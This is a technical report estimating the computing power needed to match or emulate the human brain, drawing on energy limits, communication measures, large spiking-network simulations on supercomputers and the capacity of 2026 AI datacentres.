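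Hearing might need more computing power than the table shows, because it depends on precise timing. Neurons that help an owl locate sounds respond to differences of less than ten microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear. Ten microseconds is a tenth of the time step in most detailed brain models. Using such short steps will hardly affect the total if only a few circuits need them, but if the whole brain does, all the estimates that use a fixed time step are too low.

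A simulated body can take more computing power than all the senses, depending on how realistic it has to be. Robotics researchers' physics software can simulate a jointed human figure faster than real time on one processor core, using less than 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The 600-muscle body model that Sandberg and Bostrom describe would take at least a thousand times as much, which is a large share of the total only on the lower estimates for the brain. An emulation would also need body signals such as hormones, in a form the brain model can use. Zanichelli and colleagues say that modellers do not yet routinely connect brain models to bodies and surroundings.

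### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human senses gather about a billion bits per second, while behaviour conveys only about ten. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for speaking, playing video games and memorising packs of cards. The input rate is about 100 million times the output rate, and they ask why the brain needs so many neurons to produce so little output.

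One objection is that these tasks measure only deliberate choices. A person running over rough ground controls hundreds of muscles many times a second, almost entirely without being aware of it. If 600 muscles each need one bit of new instruction ten times a second, that is 6,000 bits per second. People also see, understand and remember things they don't act on at the time.

The low rate is also weak evidence of how much computing power the brain needs, because a short output can take many operations to produce, as when a chess program chooses a move.

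## Limits from energy and communication

Carlsmith's limit method uses the brain's 20-watt power consumption to set an upper limit on its computing, without requiring knowledge of how neurons work. Some physical limits are too high to be useful. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but its memory would be like a thermonuclear explosion. Landauer's principle gives a much lower limit.

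### The energy cost of erasing a bit

If a memory cell holds either 0 or 1 and a computer resets it to 0 without checking which it was, two possible states become one and the cell's entropy falls. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total entropy of the computer and its surroundings to fall, so the computer must release enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much as the cell loses. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated that this heat is at least kT ln 2 per erased bit. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

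The brain sheds its heat into the blood and skull, so the relevant temperature is about 310 kelvin, even on a cold day:

- Minimum energy per erasure: 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules
- Most erasures per second: 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

Carlsmith cites an estimate that 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes on tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins, so the true maximum is somewhat lower. Most physicists accept the principle, although some dispute remains about its foundations.

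### From erasures to FLOP/s

An ordinary addition erases information. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, nobody can tell from 81 which two numbers it added. An operation that takes two n-bit numbers and keeps one n-bit number erases at least n bits, and real circuits erase many more in intermediate steps. The ceiling therefore depends on how many erasures we assume per operation.

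| Assumption | Bits erased per operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per operation | 1 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 8-bit operation that loses one input | 8 | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 8-bit multiplication in an efficient digital circuit | 512 | 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit multiplication, one bit for each of 3,000 transistors | 3,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

Carlsmith gives little weight to upper limits based on current digital circuits, because an analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit quantities with four to eight transistors.

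These are ceilings for a computer that performs FLOPs using as much power as the brain. Applying them to the brain also assumes that its smallest useful operations erase at least one bit each on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about such an operation. Neither has to be true. For example, finding the two prime factors of a number loses no information, because no other pair of primes has the same product. In theory it therefore needs no erasures, but it can take an ordinary computer an enormous number of operations.

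A machine can avoid most erasures in any computation by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. When it adds two numbers, for example, it can keep one of them along with the total. This is called reversible computing, and in theory it needs only modestly more time and memory.

Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted expected the brain to erase a lot of information anyway. Jess Riedel pointed out that someone deciding which way to dodge a flying rock has to reduce the input from trillions of photons to "left" or "right". Jared Kaplan thought computing systems rarely do much with a bit before erasing it. Christiano was less sure, because if evolution had found useful reversible operations, brains might have relied on them from the start.

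The stronger argument is that reversible computing requires parts that waste almost no energy, and the brain's parts waste a lot. A spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, releases about 25 times kT. Brains also rely on diffusion, which is irreversible. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, still thought some nearly reversible processes might contribute to the brain's computing.

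Christiano was very confident that the brain uses at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, which would limit it to the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. But his argument depends on how efficient biology is and almost not at all on Landauer's principle, and Carlsmith recognises that this is true of the hardware arguments in general. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, mainly because several experts were confident of this and other methods give lower numbers.

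Even if the upper limit on the brain's computation is right, a machine might need far less computing power to do the same work.

### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

The blogger Jacob Cannell argues for a much lower ceiling in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He thinks kT ln 2 is too low a minimum for the energy per bit, because a device that used so little would be infinitely slow or wrong half the time. A reliable bit takes about one electronvolt, roughly 50 times as much. At the brain's low voltages, each charged particle carries closer to a tenth of an electronvolt, so a synapse has to average over many of them to get a precise result.

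Cannell estimates the minimum power for two parts of the brain's work:

- **Wiring.** He treats axons and dendrites as chains of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses at least the minimum energy to pass on a bit. At ten bits per second, the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt.
- **Synapses.** He treats each synaptic event as a multiplication with 8-bit precision, which takes about 100,000 charged particles. All the brain's synapses together again need 0.1 to 1 watt.

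He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a conventional computer of its size.

By these figures, one multiplication takes about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, half a million times kT ln 2. Ten watts could then power at most 6 × 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, even if the wiring used no energy. His own estimate for the brain is lower, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, based on 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, an average of 0.5 spikes per second and one to ten operations per spike. He accepts the middle of Carlsmith's range but thinks the range is much too wide.

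The essay led to a public contest for the best technical arguments about it. The winning entries, announced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, include serious objections to the wiring calculation. Steven Byrnes rejected the idea that a wire copies a bit from one nanometre to the next. When the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire almost at once. The wire's parts never hold different values, so there is no copying step for Landauer's principle to apply to. He also argued for calculating the energy a signal needs from the standard formulas for electrical noise, which Cannell hadn't used.

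Another winner, who used the name spxtr, checked the claim against a real coaxial cable. A one-watt signal loses 0.906 watts over 100 metres, and in theory the cable can carry 160 billion bits per second. It therefore uses about 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's minimum of about 10. Chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules, but spxtr attributed this to engineering constraints. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and now thinks the wire model is probably invalid.

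The cable shows that the minimum doesn't apply to all wires. Unlike a copper cable, though, an axon has to regenerate a spike along the way by letting ions through its membrane and pumping them back, which uses energy at every step. Axons could therefore be close to the best that cells can do, even if physics allows something far better.

The synapse calculation doesn't depend on the wire model, but it does depend on the assumed precision. In Cannell's model, removing one bit of precision cuts the number of particles about fourfold. He cites measurements of around five bits for the average synapse, which would lower the minimum energy by a factor of about 64, but he argues that the most precise synapses would still account for most of the energy. The essay also excludes reversible computing, so even a sound version of the argument would only show that the brain is efficient compared with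 conventional machines.

If Cannell is right, estimates of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more are far too high. If his critics are right, only the looser upper limits remain, but that wouldn't make a high estimate more likely. A brain that uses far more energy per operation than it needs to performs fewer operations on 20 watts, so an inefficient brain would also be consistent with a low estimate.

### Measuring communication instead

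The communication method depends on a link between how much information the brain moves and how much it computes. Christiano suggested expecting such a link because arithmetic units are wasted if data can't reach them fast enough, and connections are wasted if there is too little computing at either end. Evolution had to divide energy and space between computing and communication, so a brain with enormous computing power and little communication would be badly designed.

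AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The unit comes from Graph 500, a supercomputer test in which a program searches a huge random network by following the links, or edges, between its points. The paper treats neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, and counts each spike crossing a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second at each synapse, its estimate for the brain is 0.18 × 10¹⁴ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

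To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared both measures on eight supercomputers. The median machine had 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or about 526 FLOP per traversed edge:

- Low: 0.18 × 10¹⁴ × 526 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s
- High: 6.4 × 10¹⁴ × 526 ≈ 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

The TEPS figure is the number of spikes reaching synapses each second. Carlsmith's mechanistic method uses the same quantity, so the two estimates aren't independent. The TEPS conversion gives a higher result because it assumes 526 operations per spike reaching a synapse, a number that comes entirely from supercomputers, while Carlsmith assumes 1 to 100.

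There is little reason to expect the brain to share that ratio. Computer engineers introduced Graph 500 because supercomputers had become much better at arithmetic than at moving data. The ratio partly reflects that imbalance and has changed as processors have. AI Impacts says it has not investigated how similar the ratio is in brains.

We can test the assumption with a different machine and different measures. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The table compares these and two other features of the brain with those of the V100 processor, using figures from Carlsmith. The last column shows how many FLOP/s the brain would perform if its ratio of FLOP/s to each feature were the same as that of the V100, which performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

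| Feature | V100 | Brain | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication (bytes per second) | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ |
| Long-distance communication (bytes per second) | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Memory (bytes) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 20 | 7 × 10¹² |

The results differ by a factor of up to ten million, so brains and V100s don't have the same balance of resources. The two communication rows differ by a factor of about 30, and both are far below the estimate from TEPS. Carlsmith did not vet Christiano's figures and puts little weight on estimates of this kind.

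AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 connections, while a point in the Graph 500 network has an average of 32. It expects this to make only a small difference. The brain's many local connections may also make its network easier to handle than a random one.

The TEPS figure is more useful without the conversion, because a computer that simulates every spike has to deliver at least that many signals per second, however little arithmetic it does on each. Sequoia, the fastest machine on the Graph 500 list in 2014, reached 2.4 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's range.

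### Which estimates the limits exclude

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by an estimate of its operations per second gives the energy available for each operation, which can be compared with Landauer's minimum.

| Operations per second | Joules per operation | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's median) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
| 10¹⁷ (top of his mechanistic range) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 70,000 |
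| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7 |
| 10²³ (Thagard's protein molecules) | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.07 |
| 10²⁸ (Tuszynski's microtubules) | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0000007 |

The last two are impossible if each operation erases even one bit. They would require proteins or microtubules to compute almost reversibly in warm, wet tissue, and there is no good evidence that they do. Dettmers's figure is just within the limit, but it would require the brain to be far more efficient than anything known about spikes and synapses suggests. We can't choose between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from energy alone, and the communication method isn't reliable enough to help.

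The ceiling also doesn't apply to emulation, because imitating a device's parts can take far more computation than the device itself performs. Carlsmith describes a simulation of the 6502, an early microprocessor, that modelled every transistor. The simulated chip ran at about a thousand ticks per second on a computer running at a billion, so each simulated tick took about a million of the computer's ticks. An emulation that follows the electrical currents or chemistry inside neurons could likewise need the 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate, even though a brain doesn't have enough energy to perform that many irreversible operations.

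## Human-brain-size simulations on supercomputers

Two teams have run networks of 86 billion simulated neurons, as many as a human brain has. These runs test how well a computer can store the synapses and deliver the spikes, which a count of operations on paper leaves out. This work takes so much of the time that the processors do very little arithmetic, about 1 per cent of their maximum on one of the machines.

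### Two networks the size of a human brain

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, built their model from scans of one author's brain, divided into 23,863 small blocks called voxels. The team gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and used a scan of the brain's fibre tracts to set the probability of a connection between each pair of voxels. The program then drew the individual connections at random. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with four kinds of synaptic input.

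The full model had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 GPUs. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired seven times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The time less than doubled while the firing rate rose more than fourfold, so the program must spend much of its time on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes. Extrapolating from the first two results to one spike per second, which is closer to a real brain's average, gives about 55 seconds.

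Lu and colleagues report twice as many synapses as their description of the model implies. They say they gave each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs, except in the cerebellum, where they used 100. With 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 17 billion elsewhere, that makes 23.9 trillion synapses. Both figures are well below the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses of a real brain. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses would take about nine times as much hardware, which would be 126,000 GPUs of the same kind.

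In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a larger run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They also started from scans, divided the brain into voxels and connected leaky integrate-and-fire neurons at random within the limits the scans set. Their model has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, or about 1,160 per neuron. It ran on 18,432 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

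The model needed at least 4,608 nodes to run, each with 576 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 2.7 petabytes (2,700 terabytes). A quarter-size version ran on 576 nodes, an eighth as many, which suggests that the memory requirement grows faster than the model's size.

Feng and colleagues report that the main stage took about 49 minutes to compute, but not how much brain activity it simulated, so readers can't calculate the real-time factor. The simulated activity could have lasted a fraction of a second or several minutes.

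RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs the supercomputer Fugaku, has also presented a simulation of about 86 billion neurons on that machine.

### More detail, or more exact wiring

In 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, a much smaller piece of brain modelled in much more detail. The model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the wiring and the cells' electrical properties came from the institute's databases of mouse neurons and connections. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds.

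Even this model may leave out the spikes that dendrites can produce. The website of Neulite, the team's simulator, describes the neurons as "perisomatic" models. Such models usually have active ion channels only near the cell body, so their dendrites pass current along but can't produce spikes of their own.

The run also provides a check on theoretical estimates for detailed models. Feng and colleagues estimate its speed at 7.31 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). Each simulated second took 32 seconds to compute, and so required about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 2.6 × 10¹⁰ per neuron. Running 86 billion such neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for this level of detail was 10²², or 10²¹ once corrected. The agreement is only rough, since most human neurons are tiny granule cells that would need fewer compartments, and a better program might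 avoid some of the operations.

Arkhipov thinks a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku, but whether it fits depends mainly on memory. The macaque has about 670 times as many neurons as the mouse model, so if computing time grows in proportion, simulating one second of its brain activity would take more than five hours.

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, worked on building very large networks quickly while storing every synapse individually. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. It had one excitatory and one inhibitory population, connected at random, so it didn't represent any particular brain. They also ran a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons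 and 24 billion synapses, on 32 GPUs, at a real-time factor of about 15.

Golosio and colleagues estimated what larger machines could hold by having four GPUs each build their own share of a network, as if thousands of others were building the rest, and measuring the memory this used. No neurons fired in these tests. They concluded that a network of 2 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, about the size of the human cortex, would be possible on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. This is a projection, not a completed simulation. A 2026 review of the largest brain simulations by Feng and colleagues lists the Fugaku and 14,012-GPU runs but none on JUPITER.

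| Study | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Real-time factor | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 65 to 119 | Plasticity, signal delays, most synapses |
| Kuriyama and colleagues | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 | Plasticity, neuromodulators, detailed sensory input |
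| Golosio and colleagues | 1,024 GPUs | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point neurons | About 15 for the smaller macaque model | The wiring of a real brain |
| Feng and colleagues | 18,432 LineShine nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | Not reported | Plasticity |

The real-time factors don't show which software is best, because the models and machines differ so much. Even tests of the same software can be hard to compare. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tried to reproduce speed tests of NEST, a widely used brain simulator. Several got significantly different results from settings that were supposed to be identical, and finding the small differences responsible sometimes took months.

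### Why the processors do so little arithmetic

Each LineShine node can perform up to 120.6 × 10¹² operations per second on 64-bit numbers, so 18,432 nodes can perform up to 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The brain simulation sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is 1.1 per cent of that. The mouse simulation on Fugaku reached about 1.8 per cent of what its nodes achieve on the standard test for ranking supercomputers.

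The GPU run seems to have made even less use of its hardware. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), a commentary on the run, puts the computing power of its GPUs at about a tenth of an exascale machine's, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If each neuron takes 40 operations per millisecond and fires seven times per second, and each spike arriving at a synapse takes one operation, the model needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per simulated second. The GPUs could have done this arithmetic in 0.04 seconds, but the simulation took 65 seconds.

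We can see where the time goes by following a spike from one neuron to its targets.

**Sending the spike.** The neurons that receive a spike are spread over many processors, so the program has to send the spike to all of those processors. In the LineShine run, each of the roughly 295,000 processes (separately running copies of the program) sent spikes to 19,000 others on average, in messages that averaged 357 bytes. Network links work at close to full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, because every packet has a fixed overhead. Feng and colleagues calculate that 357-byte messages would use only about 4 per cent of a link's capacity.

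Both teams therefore reorganised the traffic. Feng and colleagues combine messages that are going the same way. They also send spikes in the background while the processors do other work, which is possible because a spike in their model takes an average of 76 time steps to travel along an axon. This made the whole simulation run 59 to 262 per cent faster than it did with standard communication routines.

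Lu and colleagues put neurons that exchange many spikes on the same GPU, which roughly halved the traffic on the busiest connections. They also divided the GPUs into groups and sent messages between groups through relays, which cut the number of separate messages to about its square root. A GPU that would otherwise connect directly to thousands of others might then need only a hundred or so connections.

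**Finding the synapses.** When the message arrives, the receiving processor looks up which of its neurons the spike affects, reads each synapse's weight and adds it to that neuron's input. This takes almost no arithmetic but a lot of reading. A LineShine node can read about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second from its fastest memory, so a program has to perform about 15 operations for every byte it reads to reach the node's maximum speed. If a synapse takes 12 bytes to describe and two operations to process, the node can't do more than 1.3 × 10¹² operations per second, or 1.1 per cent of that maximum.

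This estimate equals the measured figure partly by luck, because the 12 bytes and two operations are assumptions and the program does other work too. But it shows that a utilisation of 1 per cent isn't a sign of bad programming. Scattered data makes the problem worse, because memory delivers data in blocks and the neurons that a spike affects are usually stored far apart. The processor therefore uses a few bytes of a block and discards the rest.

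Two spikes may also reach the same neuron at once. If two threads (parallel streams of instructions) add them to the neuron's input at the same moment, one addition can be lost. Programs usually prevent this by making one thread wait. Feng and colleagues instead give each thread its own set of neurons, so that no two threads write to the same place.

A neuron's next state depends on the spikes it has received, so no processor can get far ahead of the others. In the GPU simulation, the processors exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond, and all of them wait until the last one has finished. Some brain regions have many more connections than others, so it is hard to give every processor the same amount of work. The simulation runs 65 times slower than real time, so each round takes 65 milliseconds on average. To run in real time, the machine would have to complete the updates, the spike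 exchange and the waiting within one millisecond.

The teams identify different bottlenecks. Golosio and colleagues say that communication between nodes is the main one for large networks of point neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the platform that Lu and colleagues used, lists memory access and memory size as well as communication. The LineShine results suggest that memory access matters most once the software hides the communication well. A test on 144 nodes reached 1.2 per cent of the hardware's maximum speed, hardly more than the run on 18,432 nodes, so the size of the network between nodes can't be the main reason for the low percentage.

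Communication still limits how much a simulation gains from extra processors. When Feng and colleagues simulated a half-size brain on eight times as many nodes, the simulation ran less than six times as fast, because each node had too little computation left to keep it busy while messages were being sent.

### Processing speed has grown faster than memory speed

*AI and Memory Wall*, a study of AI hardware, compares how fast these parts of a computer have improved. The last column is calculated from the study's growth rates.

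| Part of the computer | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak processing speed | 3.0 times | 60,000 times | 4 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 100 times | 10 years |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4 times | 30 times | 14 years |

*AI and Memory Wall* (2024) points out that moving data is also becoming the main limit on running large AI models. But those models have an advantage over brain simulations because they mostly process large, regular blocks of numbers and can use each number many times after reading it.

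Given these rates, a forecast for brain simulations based on FLOP/s may be too optimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a tenfold error to shift their forecast by about five years, but the shift would be about ten years if the simulation depends on memory bandwidth. Buying more chips helps because each has its own memory, but it also spreads the neurons over more chips and increases the traffic between them.

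More detailed models might use processors better, because they do more arithmetic for each spike they receive. Wang and Aimone suggest that adding learning and dendrites could eventually make the neurons take more computation to simulate than the synapses. That would raise utilisation, but the extra work would also make the simulation take longer. So far the gain looks small, since the mouse model has hundreds of compartments per neuron and still used only about 2 per cent of Fugaku's speed.

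### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

Processors can do more arithmetic than these simulations need, but memory is scarce, so a program can recalculate the synapses whenever it needs them instead of storing them. Izhikevich did this in 2005, and Feng and colleagues have developed a much faster version.

The method uses a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that always turns the same starting number, called a seed, into the same long, random-looking sequence. When a neuron fires, the program makes a seed from the neuron's identity and a few other fixed numbers, and uses the resulting sequence to generate a list of targets, weights and delays. It delivers the spike and then discards the list. The next time that neuron fires, the same seed produces the same list, so the neuron behaves as if it had permanent connections.

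Feng and colleagues tested this on 144 nodes with a model of about 0.8 per cent of the brain's regions. A more compact index of the synapses reduced memory use to 65 per cent of the original, and regenerating the synapses as well reduced it to 22 per cent. It isn't clear that the full simulation regenerated its synapses, because it may have had enough memory to store them all. The smallest set of nodes that could run it had 2.7 petabytes, or 27 bytes per synapse.

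The GPUs in the 47.8-trillion-synapse run had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which gave the whole system less than five bytes per synapse. Golosio and colleagues say that the program used in that run doesn't store information about individual synapses. Their own network had up to 25 bytes of GPU memory per synapse.

Regeneration works only if the connections are random and never change. A generator can produce weights with a chosen average and spread, but not the particular weights that a person's experience has produced. If each synapse's strength takes about five bits to represent, 10¹⁴ strengths take about 60 terabytes, and a short seed can't reproduce them unless they follow a simple pattern. The same is true of the wiring in a measured connectome.

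Learning causes a second problem, because any change to a synapse would be lost when the program discarded the list. The program could regenerate the original synapses and store only those that had changed. This would save a lot of memory if few synapses had changed, but in an adult's brain most may have.

### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers are designed to remove these bottlenecks. They have many simple processing units with a little memory beside each one, instead of a few powerful processors that fetch data from a large separate memory. They are usually event-driven, and their networks can carry very small messages efficiently. Wang and Aimone suggest moving towards such machines because GPUs work best when every unit does the same thing at the same time, which suits neither the brain's varied neurons nor its irregular wiring.

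Memory close to the processing units is fast, but its small capacity makes a human-scale simulation difficult. Holding the human brain's neurons would take about 75 of Intel's Hala Point systems, but holding its synapses would take about 780 systems if there are 10¹⁴ and 7,800 if there are 10¹⁵. With all its neurons in use, each system has room for only about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron has at least 1,000.

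Joining hundreds of systems would also bring back the problem of sending spikes over long distances. Lu and colleagues say that machines such as SpiNNaker, TrueNorth and Loihi might support large brain simulations, but that they don't have enough hardware and would have trouble with the brain's uneven long-range connections. Neuromorphic hardware may be the most efficient way to run a brain model, but nobody has used it for a model with as many synapses as the largest supercomputer simulations.

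### A human-size network without human wiring

The two largest runs show that existing supercomputers can simulate the activity of a network with as many neurons as a human brain and, even on the higher estimates of the brain's synapse count, at least 5 to 10 per cent as many synapses. Wang and Aimone conclude that the largest machines are roughly big enough to model every synapse. This is strong evidence that size alone doesn't rule out simulating a brain with simple neurons. Neither model has a human brain's actual wiring, so the runs aren't evidence that the result would work like a brain.

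In the model by Lu and colleagues, the scans gave a connection strength for about 0.72 per cent of the pairs of voxels, or roughly 4 million pairs. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 12 million for every measured connection. The scans also can't show which way signals travel along a fibre. Two people with very different memories could have almost the same scan, and the program would then produce almost the same model for both.

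The team did compare the model with a living brain, using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The average correlation between the simulated and measured signals was 0.93 for a person at rest. But the program had repeatedly adjusted the model's synapses to follow the measured signal, so this mostly shows that the model was flexible enough to fit the data. Each voxel contains an average of 3.6 million neurons, and a great many patterns of spikes could produce the same total activity.

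The comparison also gives little reason to want such a large model. Lu and colleagues fitted a network of only 200 million neurons, with 100 synapses each, then used the results to set up larger networks, which gave very similar signals. Since a network 430 times smaller can pass the same test, passing it doesn't show that the additional neurons contribute anything.

The team then tried a task in which a person looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. Without giving the model the pictures, they adjusted the input to its visual area until the signal there matched the person's own brain activity, with a correlation above 0.98, and let the activity spread. The average correlation over the whole brain was 0.53. It tended to be higher in regions with more connections to the visual area, which is some evidence that the large-scale wiring contributed to the match.

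Finally, the team trained a formula to predict the ratings from the person's measured brain activity, then applied it to the model's activity. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the actual ratings over 30 trials. This is evidence about how signals spread between brain regions, but the model didn't recognise a picture or choose a rating. The person's brain had already processed each picture before the model received any input.

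Feng and colleagues make a more limited comparison between a normal network and one with epilepsy. In a sample of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that processes touch, firing was more irregular and clustered in the epileptic network. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations still doesn't match functional MRI well. The fruit-fly models are much smaller, but they use measured wiring and have passed tests on living flies, so they are better evidence that a simulation can reproduce what a brain does.

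Neither human-size model can learn. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little evidence to set its rules for a whole brain. Even with plasticity, a model with a real-time factor of 65 would take 650 years to simulate the first ten years of a child's life. Similarly, Wang and Aimone want simulations to run much faster than real time because many brain diseases develop over weeks or months.

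A faster machine would not supply the missing measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They also say recordings alone often can't determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers would also need to stimulate chosen neurons and see how others respond, which is already difficult in a worm with 302 neurons.

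## Whether the machines of 2026 are large enough

The largest AI datacentres can each perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second at the low precision that AI systems use. In theory, that is enough for one site to meet nearly every estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, but not enough for the more detailed kinds of emulation. It is less clear whether one site would be enough in practice, because memory, data movement and running costs also matter.

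### The largest datacentres and supercomputers

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of AI datacentres from satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns and shares with two other AI companies, Anthropic and Cursor. Workers started clearing the land in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site held at least 440,000 Nvidia chips.

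Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Colossus 2 has a capacity of 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, so one H100-equivalent is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The table applies this conversion to four other sites, with figures from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026).

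| Site | Main chips | 8-bit FLOP/s | Power (megawatts) | Cost | Cost per 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 946 | $35.8 billion | $16 billion |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B300 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 824 | $31.2 billion | $15 billion |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1,037 | $39.3 billion | $24 billion |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $8.0 billion | $14 billion |
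| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 170 | $6.4 billion | $40 billion |

For the same computing speed, the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia requires about two and a half times as much money and power as Colossus 2. A Chinese operator limited to the chips used there would need about a gigawatt to reach 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first, while Epoch AI's directory of datacentres puts Colossus 2 first. The order is uncertain, because Epoch AI expects only about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The power figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40 per cent at peak.

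A datacentre is also not necessarily one machine. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as a single site, even if no fast network connects them. Several customers may also split a site's chips.

Supercomputers are much smaller. TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of the fastest ones, ranks LineShine first, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The ranking uses Linpack, which measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), LineShine draws 42 megawatts, and all 500 machines together reach 1.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Only 27 are new, the fewest in the list's history. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up the memory and other components.

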